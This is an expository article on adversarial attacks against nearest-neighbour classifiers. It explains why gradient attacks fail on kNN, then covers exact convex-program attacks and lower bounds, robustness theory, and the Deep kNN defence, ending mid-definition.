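# Gradient-based attacks on nearest-neighbour and other non-differentiable classifiers

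## How nearest-neighbour classifiers decide, and why their gradients are useless to an attacker

A gradient-based attack fools a machine-learning classifier by taking an input it labels correctly and changing that input step by step, following the derivative of a loss function, until the classifier mislabels it. Researchers developed these attacks for neural networks, which consist almost entirely of differentiable operations. But a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier labels an input by majority vote among the k training samples closest to it, a decision tree passes the input through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, and some neural networks contain a step that rounds or selects. In all of these, the derivative is zero or undefined somewhere the attack needs it, so the standard attacks stall even where a tiny change to the input would flip the label. Researchers try either to find such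 changes by other means or to restore a usable derivative. Most of this work uses small image datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels.

This section starts with the kNN classifier because its decision rule can be written in one line and two training samples are enough to show the problem with its gradient.

### The attack problem

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gives a different, wrong label. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) sets no limit on the size of the change and counts any input with a different label from x as adversarial for x. The best adversarial example is the one closest to x, which depends on the distance measure used.

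The perturbation δ is the vector that the attacker adds to x. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, whereas switching one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both. Because the norms can differ this much, results in one can't be compared directly with results in the other, and papers on kNN use both. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge that neither norm perfectly measures what a person would notice, but they use them because earlier papers did.

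A white-box attacker has the whole model, which for a neural network means the architecture and the weights. A kNN classifier has no weights, and *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) treats the training set as their equivalent. The white-box attacker therefore has every training sample with its label, and knows k and the distance measure. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers.

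The attack problem comes in two forms. One fixes a budget d and looks for the most damaging change within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le d,$$

where y is the correct label and L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse on y. The outcome for each input is a success or a failure, and the usual summary is the classifier's accuracy under attack at that budget. The other form asks for the smallest change that works at all:

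$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x).$$

The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction at x. Yang and colleagues call the length of this perturbation the robustness radius at x. Attacks are compared here by the average length of the perturbations they find over test inputs, and a better attack has a smaller average.

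The forms are closely related, because an attack within budget d can succeed exactly when the minimum perturbation is no larger than d. In both forms, any perturbation that an attack finds is only an upper bound on the minimum. The classifier fails at that distance, but it may also fail at a smaller one. Carlini and Wagner add that if the attack is weak and often fails, the bound may be useless.

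### How gradient attacks use a network's loss

A neural network turns an input into one score per class (the logits) and assigns the class with the highest score. The scores vary smoothly, or at least continuously, with the pixels. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers and can continue to the input, which yields the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

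$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Crude as it is, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps in place of the single large one and pulls the result back into the norm ball whenever it strays outside. Both address the fixed-budget form. The Carlini-Wagner attack goes after the minimum norm, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives its objective as

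$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_t\Big)^{+},$$

where Z are the logits, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and the superscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The second term falls as class t catches up with the leading class and vanishes once it is ahead. A search over the constant c finds the balance that gives the shortest successful perturbation. More recent practice bundles attacks together: *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a standardised ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks, as the tool that exposed inflated robustness claims across the literature.

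Gradient-based attacks need a loss that changes when the input changes slightly. The change in the loss can be tiny, because gradient descent only needs the direction in which the loss increases.

### The vote and its regions

Let the training set be $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. For an input x, sort the samples by Euclidean distance and write $\pi_1(x)$ for the index of the nearest, $\pi_2(x)$ for the next, and so on. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, write the classifier as

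$$\operatorname{knn}(x)=\operatorname{Maj}\big(y_{\pi_1(x)},\dots,y_{\pi_k(x)}\big),$$

with Maj for the most frequent label.

For k = 1 this rule cuts the input space into Voronoi cells. The cell of a training sample v contains all points at least as close to v as to any other sample, and every point in it gets v's label. The cells have flat walls. A point p is closer to sample u than to sample w when $\|p-u\|^2\le\|p-w\|^2$; expand both sides, and the $\|p\|^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

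$$2\,(w-u)\cdot p\;\le\;\|w\|^2-\|u\|^2.$$

This inequality is linear in p, so its solutions form a half-space bounded by the bisector of u and w, the set of points equally far from both. A cell is the intersection of n − 1 such half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron.

For larger k, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, define an order-k cell as the set of points that share the same k nearest samples. Each of those k samples must be closer to the point than each of the other n − k samples. This gives k(n − k) linear inequalities, so the cell is again convex. The same k samples vote throughout the cell, so the label cannot change within it.

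A function that is constant on a region has zero derivative everywhere inside it. This applies to a nearest-neighbour classifier's vote shares as well as its label. An attacker might replace "class A" with "four votes out of five for class A" to get something like a logit, but the resulting function would have a few more steps and still have zero slope between them.

At a wall between cells with different labels, the function jumps and has no derivative. The function is constant right up to the wall, so an attack gets no gradient signal as the input approaches. Sitawarin and Wagner noted in their 2019 paper that the function that determines whether a training sample gets a vote is not continuous, and that its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Many walls produce no jump, because crossing them only replaces one voter with another of the same class.

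### Two samples and one input

In an example with k = 1, the training set has two points in the plane, a = (0, 0) from class A and b = (2, 0) from class B. The input z = (0, 3) is at distance 3 from a and √13, about 3.61, from b, so the classifier assigns z to class A. With u = a and w = b, the inequality above becomes 4p₁ ≤ 4. The boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate equals 1, with A to its left and B to its right.

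The nearest point to z on that line is (1, 3), so the minimum-norm perturbation is (1, 0), with length 1. The two samples tie on the line itself, so the perturbation must strictly be slightly longer than 1.

If we code the label as 0 for A and 1 for B, every point within distance 1 of z has the value 0, so both partial derivatives at z are 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). FGSM multiplies the sign of this gradient by ε and adds the result to z, so it returns z unchanged, however large ε is. PGD repeats the same null step. If the label replaces the logits in the Carlini-Wagner objective, the second term contributes nothing to the gradient, but the norm term still does. An optimiser that starts from a perturbation that falls short of the boundary therefore shrinks it back to zero.

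A random starting point can make PGD succeed here. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1.25, one start in ten already lies to the right of the boundary. Those starts succeed by chance, and such successes quickly become rarer as dimensions are added. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a random perturbation typically has about 1/28 of its length along any fixed direction, so it would have to be roughly 28 times as long as the optimal one to get equally far towards a given boundary.

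Estimating the gradient from small differences does not help either. This method evaluates the model at two nearby points and divides the change in output by the distance between them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which tests classifiers built on similarity functions, uses steps between 0.0001 and 0.001 to check for gradient masking, where a model appears robust because its gradients are useless. If the estimated gradient works better in an attack than the exact one, something is wrong with the exact one. At z both would be zero, so the check would pass even though the gradients are useless. Attacks that use only labels, such as HopSkipJump, avoid this problem, but they ignore the training set that a white-box attacker has.

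For that training set, a much simpler attack is to walk straight from z towards b until the label changes. The path z + t(2, −3) meets the boundary at t = 0.5, at the point (1, 1.5), after a distance of √13/2, or about 1.80. The attack works, but the distance is 80% longer than the minimum. Gradient descent on the squared distance to b, which is smooth, follows the same line. Before reaching the boundary, the path moves 1 to the right and 1.5 downwards. The downward movement is wasted because it lowers the squared distances to a and b by the same amount.

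For k = 1, the best perturbation does not always lie on a straight line to a training sample of another class. Sitawarin and Wagner claimed in 2019 that it does, and that trying all those lines would therefore find it. In the example, the only such line gives a distance of 1.80, while the minimum is 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, refuted the claim with a similar drawing and noted that the ratio between the two distances has no upper limit. For instance, moving z up to (0, 20) increases the distance needed towards b to about 10.05, while the minimum remains 1.

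Moving straight towards the bisector does not always work, however. Suppose class A had a second sample at (1, 4). The point (1, 3) would then be closest to that new sample and keep the label A. The nearest point that reaches b's cell would be the corner (1, 1.875), which is equally far from all three samples, and the minimum distance would rise to about 1.51. With thousands of samples in hundreds of dimensions, the nearest such point can lie where dozens of bisectors meet. Wang and colleagues point out that the number of these intersections can be exponential.

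### Too many regions to try

If the derivative is useless, the attacker might drop it and search the cells one by one. Finding the nearest point of a single convex cell is a tractable problem, a convex program, and for k = 1 there are only n cells, so this route leads to the exact minimum. The trouble starts at k = 2. Any k of the n training samples could in principle be the voters, and the number of such sets is

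$$\binom{n}{k}=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 comparison of attacks used a training set of 2,000 MNIST images, half of them threes and half fives. Even this tiny training set has 2,000 possible voter sets for k = 1, about 1.33 billion for k = 3 and about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ for k = 5. A machine that processed a thousand cells per second, one for each voter set, would need about fifteen days per input for k = 3 and more than 8,000 years for k = 5. Each cell also takes more computation as k grows, with 1,999 inequalities at k = 1 and 9,975 at k = 5. The full MNIST training set of 60,000 images has around 10²⁴⁹ possible voter sets for k = 75, the value used in one of the defences that Sitawarin and Wagner attack.

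These are worst-case figures. Many of the sets correspond to no point. For example, with samples at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no position has 0 and 2 as its two nearest neighbours, because 1 is always closer than one of them. Other cells are too far from the input for a sensible search to reach. How much this reduces the count in practice is an empirical question. But an attacker who examines only some of the cells can't guarantee having found the minimum, and Sitawarin and colleagues argue that picking a fixed selection of nearby cells misses exponentially more of them as k grows.

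To label an input, the classifier only computes n distances and keeps the k smallest. The combinatorial problem arises when someone wants to find the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, including a defender who wants to measure robustness accurately.

### A network in front of the vote

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing most images, so several proposed defences first pass the input x through a neural network and run the nearest-neighbour vote on the network's internal representation, φ(x). The gradient of the resulting classifier, knn(φ(x)), is still zero, because the chain rule multiplies the network's derivative by the derivative of the vote, which is zero.

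With the network φ, the cells are still convex polyhedra in the space of representations, but the attacker has to change the input, and the set of inputs that φ maps into a convex cell need not be convex. For example, let φ(x) = x² and let the cell be all representations of at least 4. The inputs that land in it are x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 2, which form two separate pieces. The network turns linear conditions on the representation into non-linear conditions on the input, which is why, as Sitawarin and Wagner explain, the cell-by-cell programs for plain kNN do not carry over to these defences.

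An attacker who replaces the vote with a smooth loss then faces a non-convex problem. Descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. In 2020 the same authors found that attacks on defences of this type did get stuck at local minima, and that adding random noise at the start did not fully solve the problem. Gradient attacks on ordinary neural networks face the same difficulty and still work well enough, so the obstacle specific to kNN is the flat vote.

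### What a failed attack is worth

In the two-sample example, moving b changes how robust the classifier is at z. With b at (0.02, 0), the boundary is at 0.01, and a perturbation barely longer than that changes the label. With b at (2000, 0), the boundary is at 1000, and the classifier is robust at z for any practical purpose. The gradient at z is (0, 0) in both cases, so FGSM and PGD, started from z, return z. An evaluation that relied on them would show perfect accuracy under attack at every budget, wherever the boundary was, so it would not measure robustness.

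An attacker cannot rely on adversarial examples made for another model either. Such examples often transfer from one neural network to another, but Yang and colleagues report that those made for neural networks and similar models fail to transfer to nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers. This failure can also make these classifiers look robust when they may not be.

Carlini and Wagner had found the same false sense of security with defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. It cut the success rate of the attacks of the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner changed the attack and succeeded against the same defence on every image they tried.

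## Exact attacks on plain nearest-neighbour classifiers

For k = 1, an attacker can find the minimum-norm perturbation exactly without differentiating the classifier, because Voronoi cells are convex and the search reduces to a set of standard convex problems. Wang and colleagues used this to build an attack that takes a few seconds per image on the full MNIST training set. Yang and colleagues extended the idea to any classifier whose label is constant on convex regions. Neither group could keep the attack both exact and fast enough to be practical for larger k.

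### One program per sample of another class

Let z be a correctly labelled input, and pick a training sample $x_j$ from another class. Wang and colleagues look for the shortest δ that brings z + δ at least as close to $x_j$ as to every sample of the correct class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z+\delta-x_j\|^2\le\|z+\delta-x_i\|^2\ \text{ for every } x_i \text{ of the correct class}.$$

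The squared terms in δ cancel, as they did for the cell walls, which leaves

$$(x_j-x_i)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\big(\|z-x_i\|^2-\|z-x_j\|^2\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program. It needs no constraints against the other wrong-class samples, because the label is still wrong if one of them is closer to z + δ than $x_j$ is. On MNIST this leaves roughly 6,000 constraints, compared with 59,999 for the full Voronoi cell of $x_j$.

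The attacker solves one such program for each wrong-class sample and keeps the shortest solution. No successful perturbation can be shorter, because each one makes some wrong-class sample the nearest and so satisfies that sample's constraints.

In the two-sample example, with z = (0, 3), b is the only wrong-class sample and a the only correct one. The difference b − a is (2, 0), and the squared distances from z are 9 to a and 13 to b, so the single constraint is 2δ₁ − 2 ≥ 0, or δ₁ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies it is (1, 0), the true minimum. Including the second class-A sample at (1, 4) adds the constraint δ₁ − 4δ₂ ≥ 5.5. The shortest vector is then (1, −1.125), with length 1.51, which moves z to the corner where the bisectors meet.

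The solver finds such corners without needing a list of them. Building the whole Voronoi diagram first would take an amount of computation that grows like $n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ in $d$ dimensions, or $n^{392}$ for MNIST, whereas convex quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time. Wang and colleagues call this surprising because the corresponding problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker minimises a number v subject to −v ≤ δᵢ ≤ v for every coordinate, which gives a linear program. The other constraints do not change, because the classifier still uses Euclidean distance. The method could fail if the classifier used another distance, because Voronoi cells need not be convex outside the ℓ2 norm (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*). The programs as written also allow pixel values below 0 or above 1. Two more linear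 constraints per pixel would rule these out and keep the problem convex.

### A lower bound from the dual problem

The same program also yields lower bounds on the minimum perturbation, through its dual. Write $a_i=x_j-x_i$ and $b_i=\tfrac12(\|z-x_i\|^2-\|z-x_j\|^2)$, so that each constraint becomes $a_i\cdot\delta+b_i\ge0$, and give each constraint a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$. For any δ that satisfies the constraints, the weighted sum is not negative, so subtracting it cannot increase the objective:

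$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2-\sum_i\lambda_i\,(a_i\cdot\delta+b_i).$$

The right-hand side reaches its lowest value over all δ at $\delta=\sum_i\lambda_i a_i$. Substituting that gives

$$D(\lambda)=-\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i a_i\Big\|^2-\sum_i\lambda_i b_i.$$

For any choice of weights λ, $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$ is at least D(λ) for every δ that satisfies the program's constraints. The dual problem is to find the weights that maximize D(λ), and for these programs the maximum equals the original minimum.

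With two samples there is one weight, λ, and D(λ) = 2λ − 2λ². Guessing λ = 0.25 gives D = 0.375, which proves that the perturbation's length is at least √0.75, or about 0.87. The best weight, λ = 0.5, raises this lower bound to exactly 1. A poor guess still gives a valid bound, but a weaker one.

If only one weight is non-zero, the best value has a closed form, and the resulting bound is the distance from z to the bisector of $x_i$ and $x_j$:

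$$\frac{\max\big(\|z-x_j\|^2-\|z-x_i\|^2,\,0\big)}{2\,\|x_j-x_i\|}.$$

To get closer to $x_j$ than to every correct-class sample, the input has to cross the bisector between $x_j$ and each of those samples, so the perturbation is at least as long as the distance to the farthest bisector. In the three-sample example, the two bisectors lie at distances 1 and 1.33, so the bound is 1.33, while the true minimum is 1.51. The smallest of these bounds over all wrong-class samples certifies that no shorter perturbation changes the classifier's label. A defender can compute it without solving any optimization programs.

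### From days to seconds

Full MNIST has about 54,000 wrong-class samples for each test image. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one program with n = 6,000. At that rate, solving one program per wrong-class sample would take twelve and a half days for each test image.

Most of the saving comes from skipping programs. The algorithm sorts the wrong-class samples by distance from z, solves the program for the nearest one and records the length of the solution. Before solving each further program, it computes the bisector bound and skips the program if the bound exceeds the length of the shortest perturbation found so far. Checking eight correct-class samples per program is enough. On MNIST, the algorithm solved an average of 2.53 programs per image, with a mean running time of 8.3 seconds. Without sorting, it solved an average of 25.49, and the mean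 running time was 36.7 seconds.

The algorithm also drops constraints within a program. If z lies on $x_j$'s side of a bisector, and farther from the bisector than the perturbation can reach, the bisector's constraint cannot affect the solution.

Greedy coordinate ascent on the dual then solves what is left. All weights start at zero. The algorithm picks the weight with the largest permitted gradient, sets it to its best value while holding the others fixed, and repeats. In the three-sample example, the lower bound rises to 1.334 after one update, 1.496 after two and 1.505 after three, which is the true minimum to three decimals. This is also gradient-based optimisation, but it uses the gradient of the dual function, which is smooth. The method suits the problem because most weights stay at zero. In 100 MNIST programs, the solutions had about 50 non-zero weights out of some 7,600. Each non-zero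 weight corresponds to a bisector that passes through the solution. On a tenth of the MNIST training set, this solver was more than 60 times as fast as three general-purpose ones.

### How far other attacks were from the minimum

Wang and colleagues ran the exact method and several others on 100 correctly classified test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. They tuned every attack to succeed on all images. The mean ℓ2 norms for k = 1 were:

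| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from bisector distances | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Programs for the ten nearest wrong-class samples | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Program for the nearest wrong-class sample only | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Gradient attack on a smooth substitute | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Best of ten straight lines to wrong-class samples | 1.755 | 1.413 |
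| One straight line to a wrong-class sample | 1.851 | 1.446 |
| Straight line to the mean of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

The exact method took 178 seconds for the 100 MNIST images, about a third of the time for ten straight lines. Solving only a single program took 44 seconds and gave perturbations only 3% longer than the exact method's.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) wrongly took the best straight line to be optimal for k = 1. The straight-line rows show how much longer than necessary the resulting perturbations are in practice. Suppose the relevant bisector lies at distance h from z, and the line to $x_j$ makes an angle θ with the perpendicular to that bisector. The walk then covers h / cos θ, which equals the minimum only if the line is perpendicular to the bisector.

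The excess was moderate on the real digits of MNIST, where one straight line was 24% too long and the best of ten was 18% too long. The single line and the single program both aim at one nearby sample, so the drop from 1.851 for the line to 1.530 for the program comes almost entirely from a better direction. Trying more samples removes only another 0.039. Searching along all 54,000 lines might shorten the distance somewhat, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. Sitawarin and Wagner had not claimed that their attack was optimal for k above 1.

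### One nearest neighbour against a convolutional network

The exact method also let Wang and colleagues compare a 1-NN classifier with a small convolutional network (two convolutional and two fully connected layers) in a way that attacks alone could not support. They allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget).

On MNIST, the network misclassified 1.07% of clean images and 81.68% of attacked ones, while the 1-NN classifier misclassified 3.41% and 27.06%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rates under attack were much closer, at 81.85% for the network and 78.25% for 1-NN, which already misclassified 23.47% of clean images. The 1-NN figures are exact. The network's figures under attack are only lower bounds on its error. The verification method could not guarantee a correct label for any image, so the upper bound was 100%.

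This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues describe the network's layers but mention no adversarial training, and a network without it is easy to attack. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from within each training sample's Voronoi cell, and it kept 76.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. Its error was lower than 1-NN's even though the budget was four times as large, but the accuracy was measured with two gradient attacks, and a stronger attack might lower it. Wang and colleagues say they are not claiming that 1-NN is better in general, and they expect it to do badly on clean images from harder datasets such as CIFAR and ImageNet.

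### More voters

For k = 3 and two classes, the attacker needs two wrong-class samples among the three nearest neighbours, so the third can be from the correct class. There is therefore one program for each choice of two wrong-class samples to approach and one correct-class sample to ignore. With 6,000 images per class, there are about 100 billion such triples.

Wang and colleagues fall back on a greedy choice. They pick (k + 1)/2 wrong-class samples with the same label and solve the program that brings z + δ closer to all of them than to any correct-class sample. Then they drop the constraints from (k − 1)/2 correct-class samples with non-zero weights and solve again, because dropping a constraint with zero weight would not change the solution.

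The lower bound extends better to k > 1. A successful attack must bring at least (k + 1)/2 wrong-class samples into the vote. For each of these, z + δ must cross all but at most (k − 1)/2 of the bisectors between that sample and the correct-class samples. The bound is therefore computed by finding the ((k + 1)/2)-th largest bisector distance for each wrong-class sample, then taking the ((k + 1)/2)-th smallest of those values over all wrong-class samples. The computation time hardly depends on k.

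On MNIST zeros and eights, the mean ℓ2 figures over 100 images were:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.193 | 2.183 |
| Greedy programs | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.636 | 3.786 |
| Straight line to a cluster | 2.894 | 3.718 | 3.903 | 4.085 | 4.173 |

Wang and colleagues call these bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1, where they differ by 10%, but at k = 9 the upper bound is 73% above the lower one. As k grows, the attack needs longer perturbations while the guarantee gets slightly weaker, so we can't tell from these results whether a larger k makes the classifier more robust or only makes the greedy search worse. The greedy method's lead over a straight line also shrinks, from 17% at k = 3 to 9% at k = 9.

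### The region-based attack

Yang and colleagues start from the regions instead of the samples. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if s convex polyhedra, each described by at most m linear constraints, divide up the input space so that the label is constant on each polyhedron. Their region-based attack finds the nearest point of every polyhedron with a different label and returns the nearest of these points:

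$$\min_{i:\ f(P_i)\neq f(x)}\ \ \min_{u\in P_i}\ \|x-u\|.$$

The inner problem is a linear program for the ℓ∞ norm and a quadratic program for ℓ2. The polyhedra cover the whole space, so the result is the true minimum. The same method works for decision trees, whose leaves are also polyhedra.

For k = 1, the polyhedra are the n Voronoi cells, and the exact attack is feasible. For larger k, there are too many order-k cells for the exact attack to be practical, although Yang and colleagues prove that its running time is polynomial for any fixed k. One of their datasets, with 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, has about 367 billion potential cells at k = 3.

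Their shortcut looks only at cells that contain training samples. It takes the 50 training samples closest to x whose labels differ from x's predicted label, finds the cell containing each one, and solves the programs for those cells. Yang and colleagues argue that every point found this way is adversarial because its cell contains a training sample of another class. This doesn't quite follow for k = 3, because two neighbours from the other class can outvote a training sample in its own cell. The attack therefore has to check each cell's label before using it.

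The shortcut also skips cells that contain no training sample, and these often lie right at the class boundary. Suppose k = 3, with class-A samples at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and class-B samples at 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Moving right from z = 1, the majority changes at 3.25, where the three nearest neighbours become 2, 4.5 and 5.5. The cell that begins there contains no training sample, so the shortcut skips it. All three class-B samples lie in the next cell, which begins at 4.25. The shortcut therefore returns a perturbation of 4.25 − 1 = 3.25, although 3.25 − 1 = 2.25 is enough.

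### Results on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the attacks on nine two-class datasets, attacking 100 correctly classified inputs from each and measuring the size of the changes in ℓ∞. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and reduced the image datasets to 25 dimensions with principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with the 25 combinations of them that vary most.

The region-based attack had the smallest mean perturbation on all nine datasets, at both k = 1 and k = 3. On MNIST 1 versus 7 with k = 1, the exact version needed a mean perturbation of 0.070. The straight-line attack, which moves towards nearby samples of the other class, needed 0.161, a decision-based attack 0.251, and a gradient attack on a kernel substitute 0.262. With k = 3, the 50-cell shortcut needed 0.097, compared with 0.221, 0.261 and 0.269 for the others. The region-based attack's lead was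 much smaller on the two datasets with only two features. On one of these, half-moons, the exact version needed 0.058 and the straight-line attack 0.070.

These distances measure changes in the 25 derived features, so they cannot be compared with Wang and colleagues' pixel budget of 0.1. The straight-line attack also looks worse here than in their ℓ2 tests, by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.24. The norm probably explains part of this, because an efficient ℓ∞ perturbation changes many coordinates by equal amounts, while a straight line towards a sample changes some far more than others. The region search therefore probably doesn't account for the whole lead.

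For k = 1, the shortcut gave the same mean as the exact attack, to three decimals, on five datasets and was at most 0.003 worse on the rest. This is weak evidence about k = 3, because at k = 1 every cell contains its own training sample, so the shortcut can miss only a cell that belongs to a more distant sample. At k = 3 there was no exact result to compare with. Yang and colleagues also didn't test a gradient attack designed for kNN. They left out Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack on the grounds that it requires cosine distance, although its published loss uses Euclidean distances. Sitawarin and Wagner objected in 2020 that solving many programs with so many constraints still took too much computation for real datasets in high dimensions. Wang and colleagues' dual method overcomes this problem for k = 1 on MNIST, but the objection still holds for larger k.

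Yang and colleagues used the attack to test a defence called adversarial pruning, which removes as few training samples as possible so that the remaining samples of different classes lie at least 2r apart. An efficient matching algorithm finds the smallest set to remove when there are two classes, but the problem is NP-hard with three or more. At r = 0.3, pruning multiplied the mean minimum perturbation of 1-NN by 1.19 to 4.69, depending on the dataset, and by 1.39 on MNIST 1 versus 7. Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets. The figures for k = 1 come from the exact attack, so missed adversarial examples cannot have inflated them. For k = 3, pruning gave factors of 1.13 to 3.31, but these were measured with the shortcut, not the exact attack.

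### When a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust

Theory explains why separating the classes should help. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) showed in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that if k stays fixed and both classes have a positive probability at x, the robustness radius at x shrinks to zero as the training set grows. With enough samples, there will be a point very close to x whose k nearest samples all happen to carry the less likely label. This can happen even when accuracy is high. If 5% of labels are random errors everywhere, 1-NN still approaches 90.5% accuracy while its robustness vanishes.

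A larger k averages these accidents away. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), the regions where kNN is robust approach those of the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for the data. For the size n and dimension d of MNIST, and ignoring the constant factor, k would be about 22,700, but each digit has only about 6,000 training images. They concede that such values are impractical. Whether a smaller k would suffice remained open.

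Nearest-neighbour classifiers do better where labels are certain. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that each class occupies its own surface in input space, with a gap of at least 2R between surfaces, and ask when 1-NN correctly labels everything within ε of each surface. A point that close to its own surface is at least 2R − ε from any other class. If every point of the surface has a training sample within δ (here a spacing, not a perturbation), the nearest correct sample is at most ε + δ away, so the label is correct whenever δ ≤ 2(R − ε). With a gap of 2 (R = 1) and perturbations up to 0.5, it is enough for every point of the surface to have a sample within distance 1. The number of samples this takes grows with the dimension of the surface, not with the number of pixels.

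Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the data lie on surfaces. If the classes lie more than 2r apart, kNN becomes correct and robust on nearly all inputs, at any radius below r, as the training set grows. This holds for k = 1 and for any k that grows more slowly than the training set size n. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because each input's label is certain when the classes are separated.

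Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, when classes overlap, pruning followed by kNN converges to the best achievable combination of accuracy and robustness. The classifier that achieves this can differ from the Bayes optimal classifier. For example, if the more likely label alternates over distances shorter than r, the Bayes optimal classifier is not robust at any point, while a classifier that always predicts the same label is robust everywhere and correct half the time.

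They checked the theory on the two-dimensional half-moons dataset with the exact 1-NN attack. Without noise, the share of test inputs that 1-NN labelled both correctly and robustly approached 1 as the training set grew. For a histogram classifier, which takes votes within boxes, it approached 0.5, although such classifiers also reach the best possible accuracy with enough data. With noise and pruning, the shares were 0.8 and 0.7. This toy dataset is a mild test, and none of the theorems gives the number of MNIST images that would be enough.

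More recent theory has moved to other classifiers. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites no robustness guarantee for nearest neighbours later than 2020, and it analyses a classifier that divides the input space into boxes and fits a polynomial in each. One of its results applies to every two-class classifier, including kNN. It concerns the gap between the error under attacks of radius r and the lowest error possible without an attack. Up to a factor of two, this gap equals the classifier's ordinary excess error plus the probability that an input lies within r of a point the classifier labels differently. For 1-NN, the exact attack measures that probability directly, as the share of inputs whose minimum perturbation is at most r.

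The boxes also have to be wide compared with the attack radius r. The best width is at least of order $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, where β measures how smoothly the label probability varies. For β = 1 and r = 0.01 this is 0.1, ten times the attack radius, again ignoring constants. Averaging over wider boxes resembles giving more neighbours a vote, so the result is in line with the 2017 theorem on large k, though the proof does not cover kNN. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by two of them, Peng and Yuhong Yang, that fitting the training data exactly can be suboptimal even under small attacks. A 1-NN classifier fits its training labels exactly, but that finding is about predicting continuous values, not classes.

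## Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the attack with a single guide input

The exact programs do not work on defences that take the nearest-neighbour vote inside a neural network. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed such a defence and tested it with an attack aimed at the neighbours, which changes an input until one layer of the network represents it much like a chosen training sample from another class.

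### A vote in every layer

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) uses an ordinary trained network and changes only how the network labels an input. Write $f_\lambda(x)$ for the output of layer λ, a vector of neuron activations, and let the network have l layers. The defender first runs every training sample through the network and stores all l outputs together with the sample's label. To label a new input x, the DkNN then takes these steps:

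1. It runs x through the network and records $f_1(x),\dots,f_l(x)$.
2. In each layer, it finds the k training samples whose stored outputs are most similar to $f_\lambda(x)$.
3. It collects the labels of these k samples in a list $\Omega_\lambda$, keeping repeats.
4. For each candidate label j, it counts the neighbours in all layers that have a different label.

Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity of x with label j:

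$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\big|.$$

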